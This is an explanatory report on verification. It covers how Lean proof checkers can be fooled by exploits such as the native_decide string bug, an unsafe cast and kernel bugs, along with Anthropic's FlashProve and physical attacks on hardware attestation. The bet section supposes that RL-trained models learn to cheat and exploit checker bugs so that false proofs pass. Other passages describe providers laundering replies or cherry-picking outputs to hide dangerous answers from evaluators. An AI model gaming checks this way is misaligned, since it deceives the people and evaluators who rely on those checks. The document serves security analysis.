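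Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, gives a simple way to exploit this. He defines a value as true and tells Lean to replace it with false in compiled code. Ordinary evaluation then proves that the value is true and *native_decide* proves that it is false, and this contradiction gives a proof of False.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported a mismatch of this kind in Lean's own library. The company's researchers found it while using the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a text string. When asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function should return the empty string according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole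 original string. Combining the two results proves that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. Trail of Bits used it to write a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean marked as accepted with blue ticks.

The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the related memory-safety problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it roughly three hours after the report. Another contributor removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report. Both fixes are in version 4.34.0-rc1.

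Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel. The axiom list for its proof showed a fourth entry, which *native_decide* had added, so anyone who followed the official guide would have noticed. Claude's proof of the theorem uses only the three standard axioms, so it could not have exploited the bug. Still, the bug is more troubling than Hanson's short example, because the faulty code was already in Lean and the attacker's file doesn't need to contain a suspicious replacement.

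### Checkers for the checker

Several tools recheck a finished proof under weaker assumptions. The simplest, lean4checker, reads the stored proofs from the .olean files and replays them through the kernel. This catches theorems that a metaprogram inserted without a valid proof. But the tool assumes that the files' format is valid, and it doesn't detect changes to what the statement means.

SafeVerify also takes a reference file containing the statement that the reader wants proven. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, SafeVerify compares the submission with this file, replays both and allows only the three standard axioms. In January 2026, Hanson posted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify.

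Hanson's attack used an *unsafe cast*, which relabels data without converting it, to pass off −4,294,967,296 as a natural number, although natural numbers in Lean can't be negative. A metaprogram then placed this value in a definition marked as safe. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers mishandled the value, so the kernel accepted that it was neither at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor greater than that, which is a contradiction. The axiom list showed only propext, so the check that exposes the string bug would have missed this one.

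Both tools loaded the malformed number directly from the compiled file. Comparator did not accept the proof, because it first writes the proof out as text and reads it back. This turned the malformed number into 4,294,967,296, an ordinary value, and the proof no longer worked.

SafeVerify's developer released a fix five and a half hours after Hanson's post. The tool was already supposed to reject unsafe definitions, but it looked for them after the replay had left them out. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, replied in the thread that the natural numbers were a distraction from the real problem, which is that a crafted .olean file can make Lean read memory it should not. He saw no consistent defence except never loading such files. In his view, everyday Lean is designed for well-meaning users for the sake of speed, and its problems with hostile users are systemic and probably very hard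 to fix. He suspected that similar attacks would work on Rocq.

Hanson was unsure whether to call his exploit a soundness bug, because the kernel accepted a contradiction only after receiving data that safe Lean code could not have produced. This distinction matters more to the kernel's developers than to someone paying for a proof. Hanson thought the exploit could in principle have claimed bounties on a site called TheoremMarketplace. Its operator replied that the site used play money because he wasn't confident it was robust. Another participant, Vlad Tsyrklevich, questioned why ordinary users should care about gamed proofs. He worried more about other people's Lean code attacking his computer.

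Comparator, from the organization that develops Lean, treats everything in the submission as hostile. The reader writes the desired statement in a *challenge* file. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do, and exports the result as text. It then checks that the statement and all the definitions behind it match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. Users can also have nanoda check the proof.

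Reservoir's *Comparator* lists the conditions for this guarantee. The files the challenge imports must be trustworthy, the sandbox must hold, and at least one kernel in use must be correct. The reader must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge file.

Comparator cannot check whether a challenge correctly states the intended problem. Suppose solvers are meant to settle the Riemann hypothesis by filling a blank with True or False and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to their answer. A solver can instead fill the blank with the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires an additional check, possibly by a human, whenever a challenge leaves definitions for the solver to fill in.

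LeanParanoia works without a reference file. It searches a theorem's dependencies for suspicious features, such as unsafe definitions and compiled replacements, and runs lean4checker. Reservoir's *LeanParanoia* says that the tool cannot guarantee complete soundness and advises validating critical proofs against a reference.

| Tool | Needs a reference statement | What it mainly catches | What can still get through |
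|---|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | No | Theorems inserted without a valid proof | Malformed compiled files, altered statements |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Altered statements, extra axioms | Other malformed data in compiled files |
| Comparator | Yes | The same, plus attacks through compiled files | Kernel bugs, sandbox escapes, a badly chosen statement |
| LeanParanoia | No | Known suspicious features | A wrong statement, unfamiliar exploits |

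### Two kernel bugs in one week

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the kernel. One, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept a proof of False. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release note for the fix, explains that the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already get false proofs accepted by more direct means. Comparator was not affected.

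The other bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof contained no *sorry*. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this bug could be exploited even through Comparator.

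The mistake involved *inductive types*, which programmers define by listing the rules for building their members. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle the list inside the tree's definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type and checks that instead. If a type took a parameter that none of the rules for building its members mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expression that an attacker had put in its place. Lean's normal front end would have caught the error, so the attack needed a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel.

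VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates the bug's severity at 6.8 out of 10 and confirms that the resulting proof of False depends on no axioms, so reading the axiom list would not have exposed it. The affected versions include Lean 4.30, which the Fermat project used before moving to 4.33. An agent would be unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, because it requires a deliberately malformed definition.

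A second kernel is supposed to protect users from a bug in Lean's kernel, and nanoda did not have the same bug. But Kumar's proof also passed a version of nanoda that was only a week old. The developers' postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces this to an unrelated mistake in nanoda. When an expression extracted a component from a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. The proof put an expression that exploited this gap in a place Lean's kernel did not check. VulnCheck's entry differs from this account by describing the missing check on structure names as a flaw in Lean's kernel too.

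The postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. Adding checkers gives little protection if they share code. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its code for inductive types is a port of Lean's.

Separate checkers may also fail together because their flaws are discovered at about the same time. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the bug in nanoda, and the developer had fixed it a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that his AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models capable of finding such bugs had recently become available. If he is right, such discoveries will tend to coincide, and an attacker is more likely to know of flaws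 in two checkers at once.

AI models helped find the string bug and both July kernel bugs. These bugs don't mean that Lean is unusually fragile. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz episode, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Agda, another proof assistant, has had 83 issues labelled "false" on its public issue tracker, and nine are still open.

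### A bet on whether people would notice

Anyone who reviewed Kumar's Collatz proof could find the cheat, and so could Claude. Two specialists have bet $256, payable to charity, on whether this will remain true. One is a formal-methods researcher with a background in security, and the other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms.

The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but turns out to be flawed, and finding the flaw takes at least 48 hours. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time discussing the proof on the community's forum. The flaw may be an exploit or a subtly wrong statement.

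He points out that laboratories train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing an automatic test, and that Lean supplies such a test for mathematics. Models trained this way regularly learn to cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He wonders whether a model cheating during training first exposed some of the soundness bugs that OpenAI reported to Lean's developers. As models improve, he expects their exploits to get past human reviewers as well. He has also learned from working in security that creative attacks can break assumptions nobody thought to question, even about the physics of a chip.

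The metaprogrammer agrees with much of this and expects more soundness bugs, which models will exploit, but thinks experts would quickly recognize an exploit. Lean lets them inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel usually fails elsewhere. For example, the malformed definition in the Collatz proof causes an error when written as normal source code. Attacks through metaprograms also need distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for. Comparator's exported text is inert data, so experts can examine it without running the attacker's code.

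These arguments seem strongest for short proofs of startling results. Reviewers would know to look for a trick in a refutation of Collatz. A plausible theorem with a proof of millions of uncommented lines would be much harder to examine, and the metaprogrammer is particularly worried about small exploits in very large proofs. The arguments against the bet also barely address subtly wrong statements, which would count as a win for the researcher even without a bug in Lean. However, the terms require somebody to discover the flaw, so the metaprogrammer would win if a false proof fooled everyone for the whole year.

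## FlashProve, a proof of which model answered

Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a reply while keeping the model's weights secret, on 2 November 2026. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the cryptography company StarkWare. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic had earlier publicly committed to building such a prototype.

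The six systems that OtterSec broke failed because their code departed from protocols that were sound on paper. FlashProve's developers tried to narrow this gap by using Lean to prove that their protocol has the properties they claim, and by writing one of its two verifiers in Lean. According to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026), the researchers call the result intermediate progress. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* relays a TechCrunch report that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

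### From commitment to check

The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. It is a *mixture of experts*, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 17 billion parameters. They started from a third party's release that compresses the weights to four bits, and replaced the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic and lookup tables so that the calculation has one exact answer to prove.

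The provider first commits to the weights. According to Solberg, FlashProve does this with Reed–Solomon codes and hash trees. A Reed–Solomon code expands data so that changing any part of it changes a large share of the encoded version, which a verifier who checks enough random positions will almost certainly notice. The hash tree condenses the encoded data and lets the provider later reveal single entries with evidence that they belonged to the original.

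Every revealed entry could leak information about the weights, so the commitment has to hide them. The usual method is to mix random values into the encoded data, but these can mask only a limited number of openings. This is presumably why a provider using FlashProve has to make a new commitment after a certain number of batches. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

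The provider then answers the request. To produce the proof, the prover runs the whole-number model over the text and shows that the calculation followed the rules and used the committed weights. It loads the model one section at a time, so it can run on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, plus about 290 GB of ordinary memory. Finally, the customer's verifier checks the proof against the commitment and the text, and accepts or rejects it.

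Help Net Security gives the main measurements:

| | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Making the commitment | 39 minutes | Once per model, until the limit |
| Commitment size | 6.5 MB | The customer downloads it once |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second | One H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | A request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking time | 17 seconds, or 21 on one thread | 24 CPU threads, no GPU |
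| Overhead | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | GPU time, compared with the serving software vLLM on eight H100s |

The proving speed is an average over a batch. According to Solberg, the prover takes 223 seconds to handle 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together, so each customer would wait nearly four minutes for a proof. The overhead is the ratio of proving time to the time vLLM takes to read the same text as a prompt. Each request averages about nine seconds of proving, and dividing this by the overhead of 72 suggests that the ordinary run takes roughly an eighth of a second on one GPU. Checking a proof therefore takes far longer than running the model did, but the customer benefits because the check needs no GPU and no access to the weights. Hardware attestation would need much less computing, but the customer would have to trust the chip's maker.

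Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds. Enter.co's *FlashProve* reports that Anthropic credits the improvements to its own model Claude, which found new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature.

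### What supports each part

New cryptographic methods normally earn trust when other experts review them. Song lists FlashProve's technical report as not peer reviewed, so for now more of the confidence in it has to come from the Lean proofs. They support some parts of the system much better than others:

| Part | What supports it | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Lean proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge | Undermine every program that follows it |
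| Lean verifier | A Lean proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers | Accept a forgery |
| C++ verifier | It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof | Accept a forgery |
| Prover | Testing and ordinary code review | Fail on honest replies, or leak the weights |

Song, who is promoting a rival design, says the Lean proofs cover soundness and zero knowledge for a single request, but that the developers have not yet formalized zero knowledge for batches. The published speeds come from batches of 24, so a provider who ran FlashProve as benchmarked would be relying on a secrecy property that nobody has checked by machine.

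The Lean verifier has the best claim to be sound in practice, because the theorem is about the program itself. Running it still requires trusting Lean, including its compiler, and the string bug showed that compiled code can differ from its logical definition. The Lean verifier is also slow. The developers intend it as a reference and expect people to use the C++ verifier day to day.

No theorem covers the C++ verifier, so the evidence for it is its agreement with the Lean verifier, which is good evidence against some bugs. If the C++ verifier left a value out of the hash, the mistake in OtterSec's six systems, it would calculate different random questions from the Lean verifier, and the two would disagree about the first honest proof they checked. A missing check, such as a forgotten limit on the size of a number, would be harder to catch, because the two would disagree only about a proof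 built to exploit the gap. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many such forgeries the developers included in the test proofs. A customer could also run important proofs through the Lean verifier.

Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions of the system, and it doesn't promise that they match. Lean can't check whether the definitions behind a theorem describe the system in the paper. For example, a theorem about one checked token would not support a claim about a whole reply. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the repository includes an interactive visualizer to help. The code can also differ from both. This matters most for the C++ verifier and the prover, because no theorem connects either to the Lean protocol.

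### Why a faulty prover can still do harm

A mistake in the prover is less dangerous to soundness than a mistake in the verifier. Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including one a cheater has written from scratch, so the quality of Anthropic's own prover doesn't affect it. If that prover miscalculates something, a correct verifier rejects the proof. The provider then can't prove an honest reply, which is a completeness problem, but no customer has accepted a false claim.

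Secrecy is different because it depends on what the honest prover reveals. A verifier does not check whether the prover chose its random numbers properly, so a valid proof can still leak the weights.

A toy example shows how. Suppose the prover has a secret weight w and the verifier asks a question r. The prover adds a random mask m and reveals

r·w + m (modulo 97)

With a new mask each time, the answers are random numbers that contain no information about w. But suppose a bug makes the prover use the same mask twice. Let w = 12 and m = 50. For r = 3 the answer is 86, and for r = 5 it is 110, or 13 modulo 97. Anyone who sees both answers can subtract the first from the second to get −73, or 24 modulo 97. The mask cancels out, so 24 is w times the difference between the two questions. That difference is 2, so w must be 12. Both answers are correct, so the verifier accepts them and does not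 detect the bug.

FlashProve's masking is much more elaborate, but a prover could fail in the same way if it reused its randomness, or if it miscounted and kept using a commitment beyond its limit. Sable's proofs have no masking, so they suit only models whose weights are already public.

Anthropic acknowledges that the time the prover takes, which isn't part of the proof, might also reveal something about the weights, but the current version doesn't address this risk. The protocol's zero-knowledge theorem offers little protection against it if the theorem covers only the messages the prover sends. The risk would matter a great deal to a company whose weights are its most valuable secret, but it doesn't matter for Llama 4 Maverick, because Meta has already published the weights.

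### What a valid proof leaves open

By default, a proof covers one token. It shows that the committed model, given a particular text, ranks this token highest as the next one. It doesn't show where the preceding text came from, so a cheaper model could write all of a reply except the checked token and the proof would still be valid. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the technology journalist Ticong therefore advises businesses to make sure the check covers all the text they intend to trust.

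FlashProve can check every token of a reply instead, and the developers measured no difference in speed. This is plausible, since proving even the last token requires running the model over everything before it. But ordinary replies rarely pass a strict check at every position, which is a reason to accept the default.

The developers used the whole-number model to score 192 stored replies generated by ordinary floating-point software, but didn't run the full cryptographic check on them. None of the 192 matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. This is roughly what one would expect from another of their measurements, in which the whole-number model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. As with Sable, differences at that rate are enough to give nearly every long reply at least one mismatch.

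As Ticong stresses, a rejected proof therefore doesn't mean that the provider substituted another model. Serving the whole-number version would solve this problem, but customers might not accept it. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks on that version, so its effect on answer quality is unknown.

The alternative is a looser policy that accepts a token if the committed model gives it a high enough probability, even if another token ranked higher. This is much weaker evidence that the model generated the reply, because a smaller model's output will often be probable under a larger model too. Song describes a related form of cheating, which he calls laundering, where the provider generates a reply with a cheap model and then runs the real model over the finished text.

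Laundering would save money only if the provider didn't have to prove every reply, because proving costs far more than honest service. At these prices, providers may prove only a small sample, and Song's own plan for keeping costs down is to prove about 1% of replies. A provider could then answer everybody with the cheap model and run the expensive one only when a customer asks for a proof. An intruder who wanted to alter a few words would have even less reason to worry about the cost. The protection the looser policy gives depends on its numerical limits, which a customer who learns only that a reply "passed" doesn't know.

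Many services also choose tokens at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. Solberg writes that FlashProve does not check this step. Song describes the system as handling greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or decoding with a fixed random seed. If nobody checks the randomness, a provider could generate ten replies and send the one it likes best. An evaluator testing for dangerous answers might then see only harmless ones, all written by the genuine model.

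A reply that stops early also verifies, because FlashProve treats it as a complete but shorter reply. Sable has a rule against this. One use Anthropic proposes is for a developer to prove that a frontier cybersecurity model has reviewed some code. A review that stopped just before the paragraph about a serious vulnerability would still verify and might read like a clean report.

All of this assumes the customer has the right commitment. If the service under suspicion provides the commitment, it can provide one for the cheap model, and every proof will verify against it. With an open model, a customer of Sable can recalculate the commitment from the published weights. FlashProve is meant for secret weights, so the customer needs someone trustworthy to confirm which model the commitment represents.

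An outside evaluator could test the model and collect proofs along the way without ever seeing the weights. If customers later receive proofs for the same commitment, they know that they are using the model the evaluator tested. This seems to be the most convincing use of FlashProve, because it requires only that the weights stayed the same. But when the commitment reaches its limit, somebody has to vouch that the new one contains the same weights. A single H100 would need almost five years to produce 688,127 batches of proofs, but a thousand H100s would need less than two days.

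Without such an evaluator, even a genuine commitment from the model's developer may give the customer little assurance. FlashProve hides the weights but reveals the architecture, including the model's size. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM that exploits this. The provider fills a nominally huge model with zeros or simple patterns, so that most of the calculation becomes trivial. The proofs are still valid because the replies do come from the committed weights, but the customer pays for a large model that does the work of a small one.

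The prototype also works only with mixture-of-experts models and with at most 1,024 tokens of text, much less than many real conversations contain.

### No known attacks so far

Nobody appears to have published a forged FlashProve proof or an outside audit since the release, and there is no sign of a bounty or a security fix. The lack of a published forgery is weak evidence that the system is secure, because FlashProve is very new and forging a proof takes specialist work. Song reports that his own system rejected thirteen kinds of cheating, and Solberg built forgeries against Sable, but neither describes an attack on FlashProve.

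Outsiders have what they need for a white-box attack. Anthropic published the prover, both verifiers, the Lean proofs and a specification under a licence that lets anyone modify them, and it invites others to audit the work. The test model's weights are available from Meta. But the repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact, so anyone who reports a flaw can't count on a fix.

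The C++ verifier seems the best place for an attacker to start, because people will use it most and no theorem proves it correct. The Lean verifier makes flaws in it easier to find, because an attacker can generate many deliberately false proofs and run both verifiers on each one. Any proof that the C++ verifier accepts and the Lean verifier rejects would expose a mismatch, and possibly a forgery.

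## Hardware attestation and attacks on the memory bus

Hardware attestation adds much less overhead than a proof like FlashProve's, and companies already use it. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* gives the example of Google's Private AI Compute, which issues credentials to a server only after the server's attestation matches the expected values. But since 2025, researchers have shown several times that someone who can open the server and spend less than $1,000 on equipment can defeat the attestation.

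### From measurement to signature

The chips provide a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), in which the processor encrypts a program's memory and shields it from the rest of the server, including the operating system and the *hypervisor*, the software that runs a cloud server's virtual machines. Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an *enclave*, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's Confidential Computing does the same for the GPU, where most of an AI model's computation runs.

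When a protected virtual machine starts, the chip's trusted firmware computes a hash, called the *launch measurement*, of the machine's initial contents. On request, the chip signs a report containing the measurement. A remote party checks the signature, confirms that the chip's maker vouches for the signing key and that the firmware is up to date, and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If every check passes, the remote party typically sends the machine a secret, such as a decryption key.

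On Intel servers, an enclave written by Intel holds a key that Intel has certified for that machine. This key certifies a second key, which signs the reports for both SGX and TDX. AMD's chips derive their signing key from a secret seed stored in their fuses. Someone who steals Intel's certified key or AMD's seed can produce a validly signed report about software that no chip has measured.

Even a genuine report only identifies the software that started. If that software has a flaw, the measurement still matches, just as Google's verification key matched when Trail of Bits exploited its simulator.

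### Combining the processor and the GPU

An AI service needs two attestations, because the processor receives the customer's request and the GPU runs the model. The processor's attestation identifies the software in the virtual machine. The other attestation shows that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip running in confidential mode. A customer who receives both infers that known software is handling the request and passing it only to a protected GPU, and that the cloud provider therefore can't read it.

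This inference assumes that the two attestations describe the same computer. The buyer normally relies on the software in the virtual machine to check this, and has only the processor's attestation to identify that software. A forged processor attestation therefore undermines the GPU's attestation as well.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design for AI chips that don't yet fully support confidential computing. Anthropic developed it with the security company Pattern Labs to protect model weights from theft and to show that user data stays private. The loader, a small program in its own virtual machine, is the only part of the inference server that handles decrypted data. The rest of the server sends it encrypted requests. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed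 the code.

A security component called a trusted platform module (TPM) measures each stage of the loader's startup and reports a final hash. A keyserver checks this hash and releases the decryption keys only if the loader is running approved code with its debugging features disabled. Someone who stole the encrypted weights would also have to get past the keyserver to decrypt them.

A customer with a valid attestation could conclude that only reviewed code had read the prompt, but couldn't tell which model had answered. The loader accepts any correctly signed program and doesn't depend on the model's architecture. The customer also has to trust whoever decides what the keyserver approves. Anthropic is exploring versions in which other parties validate the code and run independent keyservers.

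The design, which Anthropic calls "just a sketch", requires memory that the hardware encrypts and isolates, but Anthropic says the features for sharing such memory with an AI chip aren't well established. In the meantime, it relies on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre.

### How encrypted memory can leak a key

The memory bus carries data between the processor and the memory modules. An attacker can observe this traffic with an *interposer*, a device placed between a memory module and its slot. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an interposer can reveal which memory addresses an enclave is using, because the bus carries them unencrypted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Companies that relied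 on trusted execution environments (TEEs) often argued that these attacks were possible only in a laboratory.

The newer attacks exploit the encryption. Current server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of two of the 2025 attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

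Suppose a program stores a secret "yes" or "no" at a certain memory address. An observer who sees the ciphertext can't decrypt it, but can tell whether the answer has changed. If the observer knows that one of the ciphertexts seen there was a "yes", they can recognise every later "yes" at that address. By repeating this for other values, the observer can build a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to data.

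A dictionary of this kind can reveal a signing key. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the signer chooses a fresh secret number k for each signature. The software uses successive pieces of k to select entries from a table, and someone who recognises those entries on the bus learns k. The finished signature contains two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s·k = z + r·d (modulo n)

where z comes from the message, d is the private key, and n is a public constant. As a toy example, let n = 97, z = 10, r = 3 and s = 14. An observer who learns that k = 5 can calculate 14 × 5 = 70 and subtract 10 to get 60. Then 3d = 60, so the private key is 20. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only a single signing operation to recover Intel's real key.

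Careful programmers write cryptographic code so that its running time doesn't depend on the secret. This doesn't help here, because the attacker watches the encrypted values rather than the timing.

Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption on every write. Intel left this out of the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has since discontinued the older version, which *TEE Anchor* attributes partly to performance.

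### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, needed the cheapest equipment, a custom interposer that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same location, which gives the attacker a way into protected memory. According to Intel, the attacker can then read and change SGX-protected memory at will. The Leuven team had used the same idea in an earlier attack, BadRAM, and Intel and AMD had responded with software fixes.

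WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the bus. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack's interposer costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics. The researchers extracted an SGX attestation key and told The Hacker News (2025) that this lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code unprotected.

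Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap researchers then extended their method to DDR5, the type in current servers, and called the result TEE.fail. They again spent less than $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the certified key from an Intel machine whose status was "UpToDate", meaning that Intel fully trusted it. They used the key to approve their own attestation keys, with which they could forge any SGX or TDX report on a machine with no protection.

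The researchers also tried the attack on real services. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, uses TDX to reassure users that the operators who assemble blocks of transactions can't cheat. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and profit by trading ahead of other users, undetected. On another blockchain, Secret, they obtained the network's master key by reading a private key directly from a node's enclave. This attack didn't involve Intel's attestation key, so better protection for that key wouldn't have prevented it.

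The evidence for AMD is narrower. AMD's Zen 5 processors include a feature that hides ciphertext from a malicious hypervisor, but not on the memory bus. The researchers recovered signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the program, so this part of the attack broke confidentiality without forging an AMD attestation.

For Nvidia, the researchers exploited the weakness between the two attestations by forging the TDX report and presenting a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran without any TEE protection. The researchers didn't need to break the GPU. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a press account that overstates this part of the attack by reporting that TEE.fail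 defeats the protections of all three chipmakers. A buyer would still have received two valid-looking attestations from a machine that gave no protection.

### A genuine signature on a false measurement

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described another attack on DDR5 servers, using parts that cost $159. It affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. These systems encrypt memory but don't check whether it contains the latest data (its *freshness*). The interposer drops chosen writes, and the processor then treats the old data as current.

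On TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The chip then signed a report containing the false measurement. A forger using TEE.fail steals a key and can use it anywhere, but the chip's maker could revoke that key after learning of the theft. In the DDRop attack, the key never leaves the chip, and the report comes from a genuine machine in good standing.

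TDX has an optional stronger mode that prevents tampering between virtual machines with different encryption keys. An attacker can then no longer corrupt another customer's machine, but can still forge the measurement of their own. The mode is therefore much more useful to a customer worried about other users of a server than to someone checking the server's operator.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks had only read data. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited.

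| Attack | Cost | Memory | What the researchers obtained | Consequence for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under 50 euros | DDR4 | Read and write access to SGX memory | Puts SGX attestation keys at risk |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | An SGX attestation key | Anyone with the key can pose as an SGX machine |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel's certified key for a machine, and program keys on AMD | Forged SGX and TDX reports, and a borrowed Nvidia attestation |
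| DDRop | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Control over protected memory on TDX | A genuine TDX signature on a false measurement |

### What the makers count as a break

The chipmakers don't treat these results as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel kept to its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Nvidia's documentation for its H100 GPU excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks", as noze points out. After DDRop, Intel and AMD again said the attack fell outside their threat models.

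Repairing current chips would be difficult. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update, and *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic as of 2026.

AMD responds differently to attacks that a malicious cloud host can carry out without touching the hardware, because its threat model covers an untrusted hypervisor and untrusted motherboard firmware. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that let the host run code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD gave the flaw an official vulnerability number and released updates.

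Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers a more serious case from April 2026. Researchers at ETH Zurich manipulated how AMD's chips route memory traffic, so that a vital security table was never set up even though the chip reported success. They could then forge attestation reports, and the attack worked every time. AMD again assigned a vulnerability number and issued firmware updates. But in September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described a second software-only attack on the same routing system, which can also forge valid reports.

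*Fabricked* and *Mior* produce the same kind of false evidence as DDRop, but chipmakers classify them differently because the attacker gains access in a different way. Classifying attacks by access is a sensible way to decide which bugs a chipmaker must fix, but it is less helpful to a buyer deciding whether to believe the attestation report.

Updates may also come too late to protect a secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracted the seed used to derive the attestation key. New firmware could block the attack, but it couldn't change the seed, which is fixed in the chip's fuses.

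The researchers object that people rely on these chips to stop attackers the makers say they don't defend against. Chuang and colleagues observe that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, yet many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. In some blockchain networks, anyone may join from any location by presenting a valid attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. An article on Wombatech (2025) criticizes companies that use the technology for exaggerated promises. The makers published their exclusions, so much of the blame for the misunderstanding seems to lie with those who built services on the chips and promised more protection than the makers did.

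### A customer and an inspector

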